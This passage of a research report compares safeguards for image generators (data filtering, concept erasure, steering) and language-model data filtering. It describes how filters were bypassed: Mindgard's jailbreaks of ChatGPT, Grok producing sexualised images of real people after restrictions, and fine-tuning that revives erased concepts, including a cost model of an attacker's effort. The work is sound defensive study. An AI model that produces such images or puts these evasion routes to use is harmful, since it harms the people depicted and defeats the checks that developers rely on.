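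The gap between NewsGuard's 80% and the 0.35% to 0.71% in OpenAI's own political tests is too large for ordinary measurement error to explain. It probably arises because NewsGuard counted pictures that illustrated a false claim, while OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy. If the policy allows many pictures that illustrate false claims, OpenAI's filters could work as designed and still fail NewsGuard's test most of the time.

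### Outside reports of bypassed filters

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, reported that it had got ChatGPT to produce sexual and graphically violent images. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and added safeguards, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that Mindgard had earlier reported a way to make nude deepfakes of real people, and that a variation still worked after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

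Mindgard's findings show that the filters can fail, but not how often, and the company has a commercial interest in finding such failures. The incomplete repair is more informative because it suggests that a host can block a particular attack within days and still be vulnerable to a modified one if the underlying weakness remains.

In October, the Guardian reported that Gemini had removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman after initially refusing. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Grok had made the edit as soon as the newspaper asked, and that Google, OpenAI and xAI all declined to comment. The same edit can therefore count as an enforcement failure at one company and permitted use at another. Even Gemini's failure is not quite clear-cut, because it said it had refused on the grounds that it could not alter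 real people without their consent, and the woman in the picture was not real.

### Grok's image editing

The largest known misuse of a hosted image generator involved little clever evasion. xAI offers image generation and editing as Grok Imagine, and users of the social network X could also ask Grok for edits in public replies. From late December 2025, large numbers of people used Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

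Many of the requests stated openly what the user wanted. An ordinary prompt filter set up to block them could have stopped a large share, and an image classifier could have caught many of the rest. Grok Imagine had also offered a "spicy" mode for adult content since 2025. The scale of the abuse therefore reflects what xAI chose to allow, and how little it checked, much more than the limits of detection technology. No major developer permits sexualised pictures of children, so each one that Grok produced was also a failure of enforcement.

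X responded by first restricting Grok's image tools on the network to paying users in January 2026. On 14 January, its safety team announced that Grok would also stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Charging for access reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it does not detect harmful requests. The second measure restricts the content itself, and only a company hosting the model could have imposed it on all users at once.

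The restrictions did not stop Grok from making such images. The security company Malwarebytes describes tests in which reporters obtained sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round. The reporters had told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. At a success rate of 67%, a user needs only three attempts for a 95% chance of getting an image, so blocking a third of requests offers almost no protection.

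The tests show that a host's ability to update its filters helps only if the host updates them thoroughly. They do not measure how many images people kept making, and that number may have fallen a lot once fewer people had access.

OpenAI considered permitting more sexual content during the same period. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that in early spring OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would have allowed erotic conversations, after a meeting of its expert council. When a developer relaxes its rules on images, pictures that used to count as failures become permitted, so its published failure rate can fall even as users receive more of them.

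## What do tests that compare the three stages show?

Most studies of these safeguards test only one stage. A developer choosing between filtering, erasure and steering needs tests of all three with the same prompts and the same further training. Two studies make part of this comparison, but both rely on Stable Diffusion and neither trains the protected models further. The closest to a full comparison is from language models, where data filtering lasted much longer than changes to the trained model.

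### A benchmark of thirteen methods

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 ways of stopping Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity, violence and horror. Nine change the model's weights. The other four steer the model during generation. Three of these are Safe Latent Diffusion at different strengths, and the fourth is the negative prompt, a common feature that steers the model away from a list of unwanted words. An appendix adds Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example of data filtering.

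The researchers used 5,637 prompts from four sets. These were I2P, posts from the message board 4chan, prompts from Lexica (a site that collects generated pictures and their prompts) and 30 prompts built from a template. They made 8,015 images with the unedited model, and three experts labelled each one. The experts judged 42.3% of them unsafe. Chen and colleagues then chose the automatic classifier that agreed best with these labels and used it to score every safeguard by its erasure proportion:

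EP = (N_original − N) / N_original

Here N_original is the number of unsafe images from the unedited model, and N is the number from the safeguarded model. If the count falls from 1,000 to 300, the score is 70%. A negative score means the safeguarded model produced more unsafe images than the original.

| Safeguard | Stage | Reduction, four prompt sets | Reduction, adversarial prompts | Training time |
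|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Generation | 91.8% | 96.1% | None |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | Generation | 80.2% | 73.6% | None |
| Negative prompt | Generation | 71.7% | 34.3% | None |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights | 70.6% | 94.0% | 10 hours |
| SalUn | Weights | 64.0% | 55.9% | 8 minutes |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Generation | 58.4% | 32.0% | None |
| MACE | Weights | 33.5% | 85.0% | 1 minute |
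| UCE | Weights | 26.1% | 45.6% | 2 minutes |
| ESD-u | Weights | 5.4% | 24.4% | 7 minutes |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Training data | 2.2% | Not tested | Full training run |

Steering scores highest on effectiveness, but scores vary more within each stage than between stages. Methods that change the weights range from 5.4% to 70.6%, so a developer can infer little about a safeguard's effectiveness from its stage alone.

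Chen and colleagues tested robustness with an automated search that needs no access to the model's weights. The search produced 501 adversarial prompts, and they made ten images from each. They call AdvUnlearn the most robust method, but in their own figures the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion does slightly better on all three themes. Weaker kinds of steering did badly against adversarial prompts for nudity. The negative prompt removed only 6% of unsafe images, and Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting removed 3%.

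MACE scored 33.5% in the main test, where each method had to suppress all three themes at once, and 85.0% in the adversarial test, which used versions prepared for one theme at a time. The higher score therefore does not mean that MACE became stronger under attack.

The methods that best preserved ordinary images were mostly those that had erased little. ESD-u had the best FID on 10,000 harmless captions, 17.8, and MACE the worst, 51.2. Safe Latent Diffusion's FID rose from 24.0 at its medium setting to 33.4 at its maximum, so its lead on safety came with clearly worse image quality. Its strong setting was a better compromise, with an FID of 27.7. SelfD, which changes the model's weights, did worse than that setting on both safety and quality, removing 55.5% of unsafe images with an FID of 30.0.

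Chen and colleagues also checked whether erasing nudity removed harmless parts of the body. They subtracted the reduction in harmless regions, such as feet, armpits and bellies, from the reduction in breasts, genitals and buttocks, so a high score means that a method was selective. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 12.0 percentage points and AdvUnlearn 10.1, while SalUn scored −6.4. SalUn suppressed the harmless regions more than the explicit ones, probably because its training used unsafe pictures that show whole bodies.

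The benchmark did not score prompt filters, but the prompts are evidence of how well such filters would work. An automatic tool rated every 4chan prompt as highly toxic, yet only 23.1% of the resulting images were unsafe. The tool rated about half of the template prompts as harmless, yet 75.8% of the images from the full template set were unsafe. A filter that reacts to offensive wording would therefore block many prompts that lead to harmless images and let through many that lead to unsafe ones.

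### How the set-up shaped the ranking

ESD-u's 5.4% is so low because the method was asked to erase 14 keywords together, from "nudity" to "distorted face". When Chen and colleagues gave it the single word "nudity", it removed 72.1% of the nudity on the I2P prompts. On the same test, Safe Latent Diffusion removed 67.9% at its medium setting and 93.8% at its maximum, while AdvUnlearn removed 81.6%. The advantage of steering is thus much smaller for one well-defined concept. It is largest for a vague one such as horror, where Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting removed 82.2% of unsafe I2P images, AdvUnlearn 44.0% and ESD-u 6.7%.

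The test was much less fair to data filtering. Stability AI's filter targeted sexual material, so there was no reason to expect less violence or horror from Stable Diffusion 2.1. On the template prompts, version 2.1 produced 50% more violent images than version 1.4. Stability AI had also loosened the filter before finishing version 2.1. The score of 2.2% therefore reflects one unsuitable model and provides almost no evidence of how well filtering works.

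### The comparison of 2023

In the paper that introduced ESD, Gandikota and colleagues tested the more strictly filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 and version 1.4 after ESD-u on the I2P prompts. Compared with the unmodified version 1.4, version 2.0 produced 48% fewer images with exposed body parts, and version 1.4 after ESD-u produced 83% fewer. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the attacks and defences that researchers use today.

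Whether erasure also beat steering depended on how strongly each was applied. A broader classifier judged 35% of the original model's images for the sexual prompts unsafe. Steering with Safe Latent Diffusion lowered this to 14% at its medium setting and 6% at its maximum, while erasure with ESD-u lowered it to 16% at its normal strength of η = 1 and 8% at η = 10. But the stronger erasure also reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects by 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1. Any ranking of the stages therefore depends on how much damage from each safeguard is acceptable.

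Erasure did better on artists' styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a particular artist. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21. With the artist's style removed, the average was 1.12 for ESD-x, 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for the negative prompt. ESD-x also did the least harm to the styles of other artists. An edit to the layers that read the prompt can easily target an artist's name, so this result may not hold for nudity.

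Research has shown that even harmless fine-tuning can bring back concepts erased from a model. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' earlier conclusion that erasure made a model's weights safe to distribute because users could not switch it off as they could a filter. Their experiments did not reveal the problem because they tested only prompts.

### What a clean comparison would need

Besides being trained on different images, the filtered models in both studies have a different text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they respond differently to the same words. Many of the test prompts come from Lexica and may include wording that people had found to work well in the first generation of models, which would make the second generation look safer than it is.

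Neither study fine-tuned the safeguarded models. This omission favours steering most, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues advise against steering for open-weight models, since users can switch it off, which would reduce the 91.8% at the top of the table to zero.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train one architecture twice from the same initial weights and the same collection of images, once with images of the concept included and once with them removed. They would then make two more versions from the unfiltered model, one with the concept erased and one steered away from it during generation, and adjust the safeguards until each did about the same damage to harmless images. They would test every version with the same number of prompt attempts, including a new search for prompts that defeat that version. They would also fine-tune each version for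 the same amount of computing time, once on harmless pictures and once on pictures of the concept.

The total-effort formula of Creţu and colleagues suggests how to score the results. If Q(b) is the number of attempts needed after b minutes of fine-tuning, and t₂ is the time to make and check an image, an attacker will choose the b that minimises

b + t₂ · Q(b)

Suppose each image takes five seconds to generate, and a model with an erased concept produces it after 299 attempts as released but after only three once it has been fine-tuned for four minutes. Prompting alone would take about 25 minutes, while fine-tuning first would take four minutes and 15 seconds in total. The faster attack determines the model's real level of protection, so a study that tested only prompts would overestimate it about sixfold.

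Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gandikota and colleagues ran such an experiment. The paired models from Creţu and colleagues would provide the most expensive part of the experiment.

### Why researchers test stand-in concepts

Researchers cannot lawfully run this experiment on child sexual abuse material, the content that developers most need to block. In the UK it is a crime to create or possess such images, even computer-generated ones, so a developer who tests whether a model can produce them commits an offence if it does. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* explains that this liability has prevented developers from testing their own models. Because of these legal limits, Creţu and colleagues studied images of children wearing glasses instead.

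The choice of stand-in could determine which stage performs best. A cartoon character has a distinctive name, which suits an edit such as UCE's and is easy for a prompt filter to catch. Horror has no such name, and steering had its clearest lead there. An abusive image combines two concepts that are each common in harmless pictures, so a good stand-in should also combine two such concepts.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*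 (2025) describes a planned group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers who may find the work distressing.

These plans became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 (Tang, 2026, *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*). According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State can permit organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. The Act does not itself authorise anyone to test, so testers have to wait for the minister to use this power.

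The same Act will make it illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a program designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as not in force. A researcher who wanted to measure how quickly an attacker could fine-tune a protected model to produce these images would have to build such a program. The Act provides a defence for acts done to prevent or detect crime, but the researcher would have to prove it after being charged.

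### Filtering against later safeguards in language models

Language-model researchers have come much closer to the clean experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design on filtered and unfiltered text. They too used a stand-in, since the filter targeted biology that could be relevant to weapons but the tests asked for related facts that are harmless in themselves. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the main training set. This did not measurably reduce general abilities.

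The main competing method was circuit breaking, roughly the language-model counterpart of concept erasure. It trains small LoRA modules so that text on the forbidden subject produces internal activations at right angles to the original ones. The researchers applied it to the unfiltered model, with and without a form of adversarial training.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model had to assess each answer separately. Neither was consistently stronger against adversarial prompts. A study that tested only untampered models, as the image comparisons did, would have found no clear winner.

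O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about the forbidden subject, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, much as fine-tuning on harmless pictures revives erased concepts in image generators, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

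Filtering has not worked as well in every language-model study. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude that its effects tend to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a simple tendency such as toxic language.

### Why images may be different

The direct evidence from image models is much less encouraging. Creţu and colleagues undid most of the effect of their child filter with 16 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card, while the filtered language models withstood about 34 hours of graphics-card time. The two studies used very different models and measures, but those differences probably don't account for the whole gap, which is more than a hundredfold.

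A likely reason is that an attacker has less to teach an image generator than a language model. Answering virology questions requires many separate facts, most of which a model cannot work out from general knowledge. An image generator needs to learn what something looks like, and a handful of pictures can be enough. It can also assemble a forbidden scene from harmless parts that no filter would remove. Casper and colleagues distinguish simple tendencies from fields of science, and many visual concepts may be closer to simple tendencies.

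O'Brien and colleagues found one clear weakness in filtered language models. When given a passage that contained the answer, these models used it about as well as the unfiltered model did. Image generators may share this weakness because several hosted models now accept reference pictures. A model trained without a concept might still copy it from a picture that a user uploads.

### Combining the stages

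Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied passage, so it helped against an attack that filtering had not stopped. Models with both safeguards were also more resistant than models with only one to prompts that included worked examples and to direct changes to their internal activations. But every combination failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Safeguards that each stop a different attack may therefore still fail when someone combines the attacks.

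Adding another layer does not always help either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false statements about the forbidden subject into the training data of filtered models, hoping these would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text on the subject made the models better at guessing.

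For image generators, the best measured combination is filtered training data with a safer text encoder. Friedrich and colleagues found that adding the encoder cut the unsafe output that remained after filtering by about a third. That figure applies only when users are limited to writing prompts, and a user with the model's weights could put the ordinary encoder back.

Some measures could even weaken others when combined. Filtering can make Safe Latent Diffusion less accurate, and the same should be true of ESD, which relies on the same kind of prediction. Either method may therefore work less well on a model trained on filtered data than it did in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier avoids this problem because it judges the finished picture, regardless of what the generator has learned.
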